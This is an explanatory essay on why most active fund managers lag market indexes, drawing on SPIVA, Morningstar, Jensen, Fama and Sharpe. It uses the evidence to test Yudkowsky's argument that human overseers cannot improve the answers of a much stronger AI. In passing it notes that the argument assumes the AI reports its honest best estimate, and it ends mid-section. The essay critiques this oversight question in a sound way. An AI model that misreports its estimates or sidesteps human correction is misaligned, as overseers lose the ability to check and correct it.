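# What the failure of active fund managers to beat the market shows about human experts overseeing stronger predictors

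## What is the argument from fund managers to AI overseers?

Active managers pick stocks, bonds and other investments for a fund to try to earn more than a market index. Most of them earn less, even though they are able, have good information and have a strong reason to succeed. A market price is a kind of prediction, and these managers fail to improve on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, uses market prices as his main everyday example of an estimate that clever people can't improve on. If the same is true of AI oversight, people who check the work of a much stronger AI will do no better against it than fund managers do against the market.

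### Funds, indexes and alpha

A market index measures the value of a basket of securities chosen by fixed rules. The S&P 500, for example, covers about 500 large American companies and weights each by the total value of its shares. An active fund usually compares its return with that of one such index, called its benchmark. An index fund buys all the securities in the index, or a sample of them, and trades little, according to *Index Funds*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It doesn't try to beat the index, and it needs no analysts to pick shares, so it can usually charge less.

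Li (2026) reports in *Trends in the Expenses and Fees of Funds, 2025* that active American equity mutual funds charge an average of 0.64% of their assets a year, while index equity mutual funds charge 0.05%. Both averages are weighted by fund size. On $10,000, the yearly charges are $64 and $5. Investors have noticed the difference, and index funds' share of the money in American long-term funds rose from 19% at the end of 2010 to 52% at the end of 2025.

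A fund's gross return is what its portfolio earns before fees, and its net return is what investors keep. If an active fund and an index fund both earn 8% gross, then at those average charges the active fund's investors keep about 7.36% and the index fund's investors keep about 7.95%.

Beating the index is an imperfect sign of skill, since a manager can do it in good years by holding riskier shares. Economists therefore look at alpha, which is a fund's average return minus that of a passive portfolio with the same exposures to common sources of return. Suppose a riskless asset pays 3%, the market returns 10%, and a fund's value swings 1.2 times as much as the market's. An investor could have had the same exposure without picking stocks, by borrowing at 3% to buy more of the index, and would have earned 3 + 1.2 × (10 − 3) = 11.4%. If the fund returned 11%, it beat the index but had an alpha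 of −0.4% for the year. The economist Michael Jensen made this kind of comparison for 115 mutual funds from 1955 to 1964, and Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, used the results to test a theory about prices.

### How a fact gets into a price

The theory is the efficient market hypothesis. In Eugene Fama's wording, a market is efficient if its prices "fully reflect" available information. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), shows the mechanism with an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he liked playing *Super Mario Bros.*

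Suppose nobody in finance had heard of the game and a Nintendo share cost a dollar. One hedge fund learns of the game, sees that the company will earn more than the price implies, and starts to buy. Its buying pushes the price up until the shares are no longer cheap given what the fund knows. The uncle buys later, at $14.81. He is right that the game is popular, but the price already reflects that, so knowing it gives him no reason to expect an unusual profit.

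Errors in market prices get corrected only if somebody is free to trade on them and keep the gain. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, says that in large stock markets, firms pay physics PhDs millions to look for mispricing, results come back quickly, and no central authority can veto a correction. He contrasts this with the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought plainly wrong. The mistake lasted because hedge funds could see it but couldn't fix it by trading, and the bank's governors earned no bonus for fixing it.

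### Errors that nobody can predict

An efficient price can still be badly wrong. For example, a drug company's shares might trade at $50 the day before it announces a trial result, with even odds that they will rise to $80 on success or fall to $20 on failure. The price is certain to be off by $30, but traders without inside information don't know in which direction, so they can't expect to profit from the error.

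Fama's formal version makes the same point. Write Φ for the information available today, p for today's price, p′ for tomorrow's, and r for the normal expected return on a share of that risk. The error in the price is x = p′ − p(1 + r), the amount by which tomorrow's price departs from what today's price implied. The market is efficient with respect to Φ if

E[x | Φ] = 0.

The expected error, given what people know, is zero. Fama calls this a "fair game", meaning that no trading rule that uses only Φ has an expected return above the normal return. The formula is hard to test because nobody observes r. A researcher has to assume a theory of normal returns, so a fund's positive alpha may mean either that its manager can predict x or that the theory is wrong.

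Fama sorted the tests by what goes into Φ. In the weak form it contains only past prices, in the semi-strong form all public information, and in the strong form private information as well. He called the full hypothesis extreme and did not expect it to be literally true. In his sequel to *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1991) added that the strong version assumes information and trading cost nothing. Both do have costs, so prices must contain enough error to pay the people who look for it. Yudkowsky accepts this and expects a liquid market to be just exploitable enough for competent professionals to earn what they could elsewhere.

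How well prices can be predicted also depends on the time horizon. The Nobel Prize's *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013), written for the award that Fama shared with Lars Peter Hansen and Robert Shiller, reports that nobody can predict stock and bond prices over days or weeks, but that it is quite possible to foresee their broad course over three to five years. Economists still argue over whether this longer-term predictability comes from mistakes or from changes in the reward investors demand for risk. Yudkowsky avoids the dispute by limiting his claim to the relative prices of liquid assets over a few months.

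### Efficiency relative to a person

Yudkowsky applies the idea to minds and machines in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article for the online encyclopedia Arbital. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to a person, within a domain, if the person cannot predict the direction of the errors in its estimates. In his example, even a superintelligence could not give the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But it would be odd for a human to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate itself. The book's supplement gives a similar example with advanced aliens estimating the number for the Sun. A human who thinks they will guess low because they forgot how light hydrogen is has misjudged how likely they are to forget it.

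The formal statement copies the one for prices. Let X be the true value, P the predictor's answer, and I everything the person knows, including P. The predictor is efficient relative to that person if

E[X − P | I] = 0.

It follows that the person's own best estimate, after seeing P, is P. Suppose an overseer (someone with the job of checking the predictor and the power to change its answer) shifts the answer by some amount c, chosen on the strength of I. The expected squared error of the new answer is

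E[(X − P − c)²] = E[(X − P)²] + E[c²].

The cross term is zero because the correction c depends only on I, and the expected value of X − P given I is zero. So a shift of 10 units in either direction adds 100 to the expected squared error. Under this condition, every correction increases the expected squared error, and larger corrections increase it more.

Being efficient relative to someone is a stricter condition than being more accurate than they are. Suppose a weather model is typically off by two degrees and a farmer by four, but the model always predicts temperatures one degree too high in the farmer's valley. A farmer who has noticed this can improve the forecast by subtracting a degree, so the model is not efficient relative to the farmer, even though it is the stronger predictor.

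Market efficiency also depends on who is trying to beat the market. Ed deHaan of Stanford and three colleagues built a machine-learning "analyst" that reworked the portfolios of actively managed mutual funds every quarter. According to Fortune (2025), 93% of the reworked portfolios beat the human managers' own over the life of the fund, in data from 1990 to 2020. Walsh (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the program used only public information and that the team spent a year looking for a mistake in the result without finding one. If the result is sound, prices that human managers could not beat contained errors that a program could predict. However, this was a simulation on historical prices. If funds had run such a program at the time, their trades would have moved the prices and reduced the gain.

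### What the authors themselves concede

Yudkowsky and Soares say that efficiency requires a large gap in skill. Someone who plays chess against a moderately better opponent will usually lose but will sometimes correctly spot a blunder. The stronger player counts as efficient relative to the weaker one only when the gap is so wide that an odd-looking move makes the weaker player doubt their own analysis. The Arbital article sets a stricter standard. It grants that an ordinary person cannot find a chess program's mistakes, but it does not extend this to every human player, and it describes agents whose actions are efficient relative to everyone as unknown outside very limited domains.

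They also admit that people sometimes beat the market. Some of their friends made good money by foreseeing what the Covid lockdowns would do to share prices. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the supplement, adds the example of Warren Buffett, who made twelve billion dollars in six years on Bank of America. They answer that such cases are rare and confined to a few prices. In the *Full Transcript* of an interview with the Bankless podcast, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that if someone could predict the errors in even a tenth of prices, they could trade only those and double their money daily, which nobody does.

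That reply is convincing about how often people can foresee errors, but less reassuring about how much those errors matter. Yudkowsky himself says in the interview that the few prices a person knows better about may be important ones. An overseer, like an investor, can leave most answers alone and step in only on the one that looks wrong.

### The argument in five steps

In the same interview, Yudkowsky says that all of humanity would be in the same position toward a superintelligence, on every subject, as an ordinary investor is toward a market price. He says anyone who thinks they see a better way for it to reach its goals is mistaken. He usually directs this argument at people who imagine outwitting a hostile AI, but it can also be applied to people whose job is to check an AI's answers.

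1. Fund managers are skilled and informed, and they earn high pay for finding errors in prices.
2. As a group they fail to beat those prices.
3. So prices are efficient relative to fund managers.
4. A strong enough AI stands to its overseers as market prices stand to fund managers.
5. So the overseers' corrections will not improve the AI's answers on average.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical, and fund records can settle them. Step 3 is an old inference from those records. Jensen, in a passage that Fama quotes, called it striking that analysts with such ample resources, who worked in the markets every day, apparently could not forecast returns well enough to recover their research and trading costs. But a manager could predict price errors and still leave investors with less than the index if the fund spent the gains on research, trading and fees. Step 3 therefore needs evidence about what managers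 earn before costs as well as after them.

Step 4 rests on analogy. The evidence for it is chess and the idea behind the hydrogen example, that any reasoning available to a human is also available to the machine. A comment beneath the Arbital article tries to turn that idea into a proof by arguing that an AI will correct any bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting its own remaining errors, so people can never predict one. I don't think the proof works, because a system could be better overall than every human at predicting its own errors and still miss one that a particular human sees. To rule that out, the second premise would have to be that the system can foresee every error any human can foresee, which is what the comment is trying to prove.

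The words "strong enough" are also ambiguous. If they mean "efficient relative to its overseers", step 4 is true by definition and gives no information about any particular system. If they mean only "more accurate than its overseers", step 4 is a substantive claim, and the farmer's valley is a counterexample. Step 5 then follows from step 4 by the algebra above if the AI reports its honest best estimate, a condition that isn't needed for a price.

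Another commenter on the Arbital article objects that few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency, since a system can be dangerous or valuable long before it is better than people in every way. The commenter makes one exception, for arguments about how hard it becomes for humans to do anything useful. Someone who replied agrees that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than a conclusion needs. Step 5 does need efficiency, because an overseer who can foresee even some of the system's errors can improve its answers.

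## How often do professional managers fail to beat the index?

About nine in ten American stock funds fail to beat their index over ten years, after fees. Over a single year, the share is smaller and varies more. It has been between 60% and 80% in recent years for funds that hold large American companies, and in some other markets most managers beat their index.

### Jensen's 115 funds

The modern record starts with the study whose results Fama used. Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, wanted to know whether managers could forecast prices. Earlier researchers had mostly ranked funds against each other, and a ranking can't show whether even the top fund is any good. Jensen instead estimated each fund's alpha, by fitting this line to between 10 and 20 years of its annual returns:

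R_fund − R_safe = α + β(R_market − R_safe) + u.

R_safe is the yield on a one-year government bond, and R_market is the return on the S&P 500 with dividends. β measures how strongly the fund moves with the market, and u is random variation that averages zero. The constant α is the fund's alpha. Someone who picked shares at random and held them would expect an alpha of zero, while a manager who could forecast prices would have a positive one.

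The funds held safer portfolios than the market, with an average β of 0.84, so comparing raw returns would have been unfair to them. Even after adjusting for risk, the average alpha after expenses was −1.1% a year, and alpha was negative for 76 of the 115 funds. Only three funds had alphas significantly positive at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce five or six among 115 managers with no skill.

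Jensen then added management expenses back to the returns, which raised the average alpha to −0.4%, with 67 funds still below zero. The returns were still net of brokerage commissions because he lacked full data on them. For 1955 to 1964, the only years with actual expense figures, the average was −0.1% and 60 funds had positive alphas. On average, the funds nearly matched the market in those years, although Jensen warned that errors in his market data pushed the estimates up slightly.

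His sample also favoured the funds because he included only those with data for every year from 1955 to 1964, which excluded any that closed during that decade. Companies tend to close funds that have done badly, so leaving those out makes the average fund look better than it was. Economists call this survivorship bias.

### How S&P counts losing funds

S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company that publishes the S&P 500, has counted losing funds since 2002 in its SPIVA (S&P Indices Versus Active) scorecards. Edwards describes the method in *SPIVA By the Numbers*. The analysts list every active fund that investors could buy at the start of a period and assign an index to each category of fund, such as the S&P 500 for funds that hold large American companies. At the end of the period, they count the funds that survived and beat their index. All the others count as losers, including those that closed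 or merged.

LeCompte reports in *Performance of Active U.S. Mutual Funds and ETFs* that S&P's analysts leave out index funds and leveraged funds. Many funds sell several share classes, which hold the same portfolio but charge different fees. S&P uses only the largest class of each fund so that no fund counts twice.

The rule about closed funds makes a large difference over long periods. *Morningstar's US Active/Passive Barometer* (Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara, 2026), a separate count by an investment research company, applies the same rule to 485 American "large blend" funds, which hold large companies of all kinds. After twenty years, at the end of 2025, about 177 were still running and about 31 had beaten comparable index funds. Those 31 were 18% of the survivors, but only 6% of the funds an investor could have picked at the start.

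The rule can also overstate how many funds fail, since a fund that closes while ahead of the index still counts as having lost to it. This is probably uncommon. Ganti (2026), in *Measuring the Managers*, notes that in almost every category, the worst-performing 25% of funds over five years were the most likely to close afterwards.

Still, counting closed funds as failures can determine whether a group of managers looks good or bad. Of 120 funds that Morningstar classes as intermediate core bond funds, about 68 survived the ten years to the end of 2025, and about 50 beat comparable index funds. The failure rate is therefore 58%, even though almost three-quarters of the surviving funds beat their index funds. The count doesn't show how the other 52 funds were doing when they closed, which we would need to know to judge whether these managers did badly.

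### From six months to twenty years

*SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of American large-company funds lagged the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026. InvestmentNews' *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (2026) gives full-year rates of 79% for 2025 and 65% for 2024. The 2025 result was the fourth-worst in the 25 years on record. Ganti points out that most of these funds beat the index in only three of those years.

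The share of funds that fail to beat the index can change a lot between mid-year and December. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2025* (2025) reported a rate of 54% for the first half of 2025, and fund managers seemed to be on course for their best year since 2022, but the full-year rate was 79%.

The failure rate generally rises over longer periods. *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, gives rates for all American stock funds against the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small companies. The 20-year rate, 95%, appears in Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent Failure*. All periods in the table end in December 2025, and the last row uses Morningstar's comparison with real index funds.

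| Share of active funds that failed | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US stock funds (SPIVA) | 80% | 80% | 91% | 90% | – | 95% |
| US large-company funds (SPIVA) | 79% | 67% | 89% | 86% | – | – |
| US large blend funds (Morningstar) | 68% | 76% | 76% | 92% | 96% | 94% |

Part of the rise comes from closures, since a fund has more time to close in 20 years than in one. A small, steady shortfall would produce the rest, even if managers got no worse. Suppose every fund trails its index by 1 point a year on average, with normally distributed random swings that have a standard deviation of 5 points. After one year, 58% of the funds will be behind. The shortfall adds up while good and bad luck partly cancel, so 74% will be behind after ten years and 81% after 20.

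The pattern extends beyond America. Edwards compares 17 national markets and finds that most funds lagged their index in most of them. The share of funds that lagged over one year ranged from 43% in China to 94% in South Africa. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Europe Year-End 2025* reports that 89% of funds that hold large and medium-sized British companies lagged in 2025, but that most funds that buy corporate bonds in pounds beat their index.

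### Before and after fees

All these rates are based on what investors received after fees. To judge the managers themselves, S&P also calculates returns before fees. Ganti and colleagues find that over the ten years to the end of 2025, 87% of stock mutual funds lagged their index after fees and 71% lagged before fees, so fees can't explain why most stock funds fail. Most can lag even before costs because other investors own the rest of the market. Among bond mutual funds, 73% lagged after fees but only 38% lagged before, so most bond managers beat their index until fees were deducted.

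Fees matter more for bond funds because their returns lie closer together. Among the professionally managed accounts that S&P studied, the gap in 2025 returns between managers at the 75th and 25th percentiles was about a fifth as wide for bonds as for stocks. A small fee is therefore enough to move many bond funds from just above the index to just below it. New York municipal bond funds, which buy the debt of public bodies in that state, are an extreme case. Over ten years, 14% of them lagged the index before fees and 83% lagged it after fees.

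Large institutions such as pension funds can bargain for lower fees, and their results reflect this. Among their stock accounts, 72% lagged the index before fees and 80% after, while the shares for their bond accounts were 42% and 50%. These managers report their own results, so the figures may overstate their performance.

Comparing mutual funds' results before and after fees has two weaknesses. First, S&P estimates the return before fees by adding back each fund's annual expense ratio but not its trading costs, so those costs still lower the return. Second, S&P had 937 large-company funds for the ten-year result after fees but only 605 for the result before fees, so some of the difference between the results may come from which funds are missing from the smaller sample.

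The bond result is harder to reconcile with the argument that prices are efficient relative to fund managers, because 62% of bond funds survived and beat their index before fees. That would be stronger evidence of skill if the managers had taken the same risks as the index, but active bond funds tend to lend to riskier borrowers than comparable index funds do, according to Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026). Riskier bonds normally pay more, and a simple count of winners, unlike Jensen's alpha, doesn't adjust for that.

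Adjusting for risk doesn't always raise the managers' failure rate by much. For American stock funds over 20 years, the adjustment raises it only from 95.0% to 97.7%, Swedroe reports.

### Where managers do better

In the first half of 2026, most managers beat the index in several markets. Ganti and colleagues report that only 38% of emerging-market stock funds lagged the index, as did 35% of funds that hold small companies outside the United States. Across bond categories, an average of 38% of funds lagged, but some categories did much worse, including general government bonds, where 77% lagged.

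Some of these wins come from holding securities that aren't in the benchmark. The index of small foreign companies rose only 6% in those six months, 4 percentage points less than S&P's index of larger ones. A small-company manager who also owned some larger companies therefore had an advantage even without skill at picking shares.

*SPIVA U.S. Scorecard Mid-Year 2025* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Didio, 2025) reports that only 22% of American small-company funds lagged their index in the first half of 2025, when large companies did better than small ones. In the first half of 2026, when small companies did better, 69% lagged. This is probably because many managers always hold some larger companies, which helped in 2025 and hurt in 2026. It's hard to believe that so many lost their skill within a year.

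Despite some good years, most funds in these markets have lagged the index over longer periods. Over the ten years to the end of 2025, 88% of emerging-market funds and 74% of international small-company funds lagged after fees. Over 20 years, the rates were 94% and 85%. In the middle-ranking bond category, about 85% of funds also lagged over 20 years. Short-term and intermediate investment-grade bonds were the only mutual fund category in S&P's ten-year results where most funds beat the index after fees, and 47% of funds in that category still lagged.

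### A comparison with real index funds

S&P gains if these results lead investors to give up on active managers, because funds pay to track its indexes. Morningstar's figures are a useful check, although it has some commercial interest too, since it sells fund research and has its own indexes.

Morningstar compares active funds with the average after-fee return of index funds in the same category, rather than with the index itself, because an index has no costs and nobody can buy one directly. An active fund counts as successful if it survives and beats that average.

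Just over 40% of active funds succeeded in the year to June 2026, and 25% did over ten years. Morningstar's analysts found the lowest ten-year success rate among American large-company funds, at 13%, and the highest among bond funds, at 45%. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026) reports that only 5% of funds that hold fast-growing large American companies succeeded over the decade, against 37% of emerging-market funds. Cheaper funds also succeeded more often, with a rate of 33% among the cheapest fifth of active funds and 20% among the most expensive fifth.

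The two companies' counts are easiest to compare over the same ten years, to the end of 2025. These are the shares of active funds that failed:

| Category | SPIVA | Morningstar |
|---|---|---|
| US large companies | 86% | 90% |
| US medium-sized companies | 81% | 78% |
| US small companies | 76% | 75% |
| Emerging-market stocks | 88% | 71% |
| High-yield bonds | 87% | 61% |

For American stocks the two counts agree to within about four points, so S&P's commercial interest probably hasn't distorted the main result. They disagree about emerging markets and high-yield bonds, which are loans to companies with weak credit. The most likely reason is that these securities are expensive to trade, so real index funds fall well short of the index they copy and are easier for active managers to beat. Morningstar's figure is more useful to investors, who have to choose between real funds. S&P's is closer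 to a test of whether managers can beat prices, because it leaves out index funds' costs.

Results for a single year are less consistent. In 2025, 79% of large-company funds failed by S&P's count, but a little under two-thirds did by Morningstar's. S&P compares all large-company funds with the S&P 500, which returned 17.9% that year. Morningstar compares funds that buy cheap, slower-growing companies with index funds that do the same. The average active fund of that kind returned 15.1%, less than the S&P 500 but more than the 14.4% that similar index funds averaged. For small-company funds, Morningstar's 2025 failure rate was the higher one, at about 62% compared with S&P's 41%. S&P's small-company index rose only 6% that year, so it was probably easier to beat than the funds Morningstar used.

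### How much they lose, and how large they are

A fund that misses the index by a hundredth of a point counts the same in the failure rate as one that misses by ten points. Swedroe reports that American stock funds had an average shortfall of 2.59 points a year over 20 years. If the index returned 10% a year, $10,000 would grow over that period to about $67,300 in an index fund with no costs and about $41,800 in a fund with that shortfall.

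That average gives a tiny fund the same weight as a giant one. When funds are weighted by their assets, the shortfall drops to 1.47 points and the $10,000 grows to about $51,400, because larger funds have done better than small ones.

Weighting funds by their assets sometimes changes the answer. In 2025, 82.5% of the funds that S&P calls large-cap core lagged the S&P 500. Yet the asset-weighted average return in that category was 19.7%, according to Ganti, almost 2 points above the index.

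Closures can also make most accounts count as losers even when their average return beats the index. Institutional accounts that held small American companies earned an average of 10.8% a year before fees over the ten years to the end of 2025, while their index earned 9.8%. But 58% of the accounts count as losers, and more than a third of all the accounts closed during that period.

The sizes of the wins and losses also differ between markets. Among surviving large-company funds, the worst fell further behind the index than the best got ahead, so an investor who picked one at random had poor odds of beating the index and stood to lose more than they could gain. Armour and colleagues found the opposite for intermediate core bond funds, where the gains from a good choice were larger than the losses from a bad one. Counting right and wrong calls would also be an incomplete way to judge someone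 who oversees an AI, because an overseer who makes the answer worse six times in ten can still improve the overall result if the other four corrections are large enough.

Active funds can look better when results are measured by dollars invested instead of by the number of funds that succeed. In the ten years to the end of 2025, the average dollar in active funds earned more than the average dollar in index funds in eight of Morningstar's 20 categories, although fewer than half of the active funds succeeded in any of the eight. Active funds led by 0.4 percentage points a year or less in seven of these categories and by 1.1 points in the eighth, global real estate. Index funds had larger leads in the largest American categories, at 1.3 points a year in large blend funds and 2.2 points in large growth funds.

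## How much of the shortfall is arithmetic?

Nearly all of the shortfall is arithmetic if we measure it per dollar invested. Stock pickers can beat the market only at the expense of other stock pickers, so as a group they earn the market's return minus their costs. This would be true even if prices were badly wrong. Arithmetic explains less about the number of funds that lag. A few stocks produce most of the market's gains, so slightly more than half of all funds would probably lag even if their managers picked at random and charged nothing.

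### Sharpe's proof

In *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991), the economist William Sharpe divides the investors in a market into two groups. A passive investor holds every security in proportion to its market value, so a company that makes up 3% of the market also makes up 3% of the portfolio. Every other investor is active, whether a professional fund manager, a pension fund or a private individual.

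Suppose the market returns 10% in a year and passive investors own 40% of it at the start. The market's return is the average of the two groups' returns, weighted by how much each group owns. If A is the active group's return before costs, then

10% = 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × A.

The passive investors earn 10% because they hold the same mix as the market. A, the active investors' average return, must therefore also be 10%, whatever share the passive investors own.

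Active investors pay more than passive investors for research and trading. If their costs are 0.8% a year and passive investors' costs are 0.05%, a 10% market return leaves the active group with 9.2% and the passive group with 9.95%. If the market falls by 20%, they lose 20.8% and 20.05%. The gap is 0.75 percentage points either way, which is the difference in costs.

### The same average in a badly mispriced market

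The proof does not depend on whether prices are right. Suppose a market contains two companies, and investors value each at $100 million. Anyone who reads the accounts carefully can see that the first is too cheap and the second too expensive. A year later the first is worth $150 million and the second $70 million, so the market has risen by 10%.

Passive investors own half of each company, and active investors own the other half, worth $100 million in total. The careful readers among the active investors put $50 million into the first company and make 50%, while the rest put $50 million into the second and lose 30%. Together the active investors finish with $75 million + $35 million = $110 million, a gain of 10%. After costs of 0.8%, they trail the passive investors by 0.75 points, the same gap as if nobody could have predicted either price.

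Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, notes that by Sharpe's reasoning, active managers lose however inefficient the market is. The average return of all active investors is therefore not evidence that prices are efficient, and it can't support step 3 of the argument about AI oversight. In the two-company market, the investors with half the active money predicted pricing errors very well. People who correct an AI don't face this limit, because one overseer can improve an answer without making anyone else's worse.

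### What American funds earned as a group

Mutual funds are only some of the active investors, so Sharpe's proof doesn't determine their average return. They could beat the market before costs if, for example, private investors lost money to them, so we need data on the funds' returns to find out whether they do.

*Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) combines all the active funds that invested mainly in American stocks between January 1984 and September 2006, an average of 1,308 funds, into a single portfolio, with each fund weighted by its assets. It estimates the portfolio's alpha in three ways. The first adjusts only for exposure to the market. The second also adjusts for any tilt towards small companies and towards companies with low prices relative to their book value. The third adds an adjustment for any tilt towards shares that have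 recently risen.

| Comparison portfolio allows for | Alpha before expenses | Alpha after expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Market only | −0.18% | −1.13% |
| Market, size and value | +0.13% | −0.81% |
| Market, size, value and recent rises | −0.05% | −1.00% |

All three figures before expenses are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the shortfall after expenses is about as large as the expenses. Market movements account for 99% of the month-to-month variation in the combined portfolio's returns. Together, these funds were close to one large index fund that charged about 0.95% a year.

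As in S&P's count, the returns before expenses are still net of trading costs. An alpha of zero therefore suggests that the managers earned back some or all of what they spent on trading, and Fama and French point out that investors outside mutual funds must have lost the same amount. They also warn that the +0.13% estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is about 0.33 points, so the data are compatible with anything from roughly −0.5% to +0.8% a year.

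This is better evidence about fund managers than Sharpe's proof, because the managers could have come out ahead and did not clearly do so. But it compares them with other active investors, many of whom are also professionals. Two equally good groups of analysts would break even against each other even in a market full of predictable errors. Some professionals may do better than mutual funds. Pedersen cites a study by Gerakos, Linnainmaa and Morse in which managers of institutional accounts beat their benchmarks by 0.86 percentage points a year before fees and 0.42 after. If that is right, other active investors paid for most of that gain.

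### How most funds can lag before fees

In S&P's ten-year count, 71% of American stock funds lagged their index before fees. This is compatible with funds as a group matching the market before expenses, because a group's average return doesn't determine how many of its members are above it.

Suppose an index holds ten stocks with equal weights. Over a year, one stock doubles and the other nine stay flat, so the index returns 10%. Each fund picks three of the stocks at random. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 36 include the winner and return 33.3%, while the other 84 return nothing. So 70% of the funds lag the index without charging fees or picking systematically worse stocks, and their average return is still 0.3 × 33.3% = 10%, the same as the index.

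Heaton, Polson and Witte (2015), in *Why Indexing Works*, use a similar example with five stocks, four of which return 10% and one 50%. Of the 15 portfolios that hold one or two of these stocks, ten miss the winner and lag the index. The average return across all 15 is 18%, again the same as the index. They argue that the high chance of missing the best stocks may cost investors in active funds more than fees do. That is true of the typical fund, but the average investor loses nothing this way, because the funds that hold the winner make up the difference.

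Sharpe overlooked this distinction. He writes that the managers who beat passive investors after costs must control a minority of the active money, but that doesn't follow. If nine active investors of equal size each beat passive investors by 1 point and the tenth trails them by 16.5 points, the average is 0.75 points behind, as his arithmetic requires, even though 90% of the active money came out ahead.

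The ten-stock example also overstates the effect because its funds hold so few stocks. A fund holding six of the ten would own the winner 60% of the time and would usually beat the index. How much this effect explains real funds' results depends on how lopsided stock returns are and how widely funds spread their money.

### A few stocks make most of the money

Stock returns are very lopsided. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?*, Bessembinder (2018) followed almost 26,000 American stocks between 1926 and 2016, each for as long as it was listed. Only 31% beat the market over their lifetimes, and only 43% beat one-month Treasury bills, which are very safe short-term loans to the government. When he rounded returns to the nearest 5%, the most common result was a total loss.

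*One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) extends the data to the end of 2025 and reports a mean lifetime return of more than 30,000% and a median of −6.9%. Shareholders gained $91 trillion more than they would have earned from Treasury bills, and 46 of the 29,081 companies produced half of that. The best 3.7% of companies produced all of the net gain, since the gains and losses of the others cancelled out.

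One reason for this pattern is that a stock can't lose more than 100% but can gain far more. Another is compounding, which produces the pattern even when good and bad years are equally likely and equally large. Suppose a stock rises or falls by 20% each year with even odds. After two years, it has a one-quarter chance of being up 44%, a one-half chance of being down 4%, and a one-quarter chance of being down 36%. The mean return is zero, but the stock loses money three times out of four. Over longer periods, the gap between the mean and the median grows.

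Bessembinder tested how this affects a portfolio by simulating funds that drew 25 stocks at random each month and weighted them by value. Without fees or trading costs, the funds beat the market in 48.7% of years and 45.4% of decades. Many real funds hold far more than 25 stocks, which would bring the ten-year figure closer to half.

Among real funds, too, most can trail the index even when the average fund does not. *Mutual Fund Performance at Long Horizons* (Cooper, Bessembinder and Zhang, 2022) studied 7,883 American stock funds between 1991 and 2020 and compared each with an S&P 500 index fund over the same months. Before fees, the funds returned 394% on average and the index fund 298%, but only 45% of the funds beat it. This is consistent with Sharpe's result, which is about the average dollar invested, because the study's average counts small and large funds equally.

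After fees, 47% of funds beat the index fund over single months, 41% over years, 38% over decades and 30% over their whole records. Lopsided returns are therefore another reason failure rates are higher over longer periods, along with closures and ongoing costs.

But they can't account for all of S&P's 71%. About 55% lagged both in Bessembinder's simulation and among real funds before fees. Some of the remaining 16 points must come from S&P's rule of counting closed funds as failures, and some from trading costs and from cash held while the market rises. The period probably matters too. From 2017 to 2025, 13 companies produced half of the net gain in American stocks, and Nvidia produced 9%. A manager who held less of those companies than the index did had to make up a large shortfall with other stocks.

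The same arithmetic could help explain why most bond funds beat their index before fees, but it probably isn't the main reason. A bond can default but can't double, so the rare extreme results are losses. If nine bonds out of ten pay 5% and the tenth loses 40%, a fund that picks three at random will avoid the bad one and beat the index 70% of the time without any skill. If this effect were the main reason, funds that hold high-yield bonds, which default most often, should have unusually good records. But in S&P's ten-year count after fees, they trailed their indexes more often than bond funds in general.

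### Index funds have to trade

Sharpe's proof assumes that passive investors already own the market when the period starts and don't trade until it ends. He said so in a footnote and added that active investors may gain from trading with passive ones. Pedersen, a finance professor and a principal at the investment firm AQR, built his objection on this point. Companies list their shares, issue new ones, buy old ones back and disappear, so investors have to keep trading to hold the whole market. Someone who bought every American stock in 1926 and never traded again would have owned only about 60% of the market ten years later.

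Active investors can profit from these trades. A company going public usually sells its shares for 10% to 20% less than the price at which they start trading. Investors who have studied the company ask for shares when the offer looks cheap and stay away when it looks expensive. An index fund that waits until trading starts pays the higher price. An index fund that applies for its share of every offering gets all the expensive shares it asked for but too few of the cheap ones.

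Pedersen estimates the effect by multiplying the amount of trading by the price difference. New listings add about 1.2% to the American market each year, and a 15% discount on them gives informed investors an advantage of about 0.18 percentage points a year. Later share sales by listed companies add about another 0.06 points. Together these would reduce the 0.75-point gap in the earlier example to about 0.5 points.

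Funds that track a particular index have a further cost. When S&P adds a company to the S&P 500, index funds all have to buy its shares at about the same time, so other investors can buy first and sell to them at a higher price. Research by Antti Petajisto, cited by Pedersen, found that an added company's share price rose by an average of 8.8% between the announcement and the day of the change. Petajisto estimated that this costs investors at least 0.21 to 0.28 percentage points a year for the S&P 500, and 0.38 to 0.77 for the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies. The index's own return already includes this loss, so even a fund that matches its index perfectly bears it.

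Pedersen describes the total advantage to active investors as modest and accepts that it may be smaller than the fees they charge. He expects it to grow as more money moves into index funds. But a profit from buying shares just before index funds must buy them is weak evidence that a manager can judge what a company is worth.

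## Are the winners skilled or lucky?

Luck probably explains most winning records after fees. A minority of managers seem skilled before fees, but even a decade of returns is rarely enough to identify them. Whether some managers are skilled matters for step 3 of the argument about AI oversight, because prices aren't efficient relative to a manager who can predict pricing errors.

### How long it takes to spot skill

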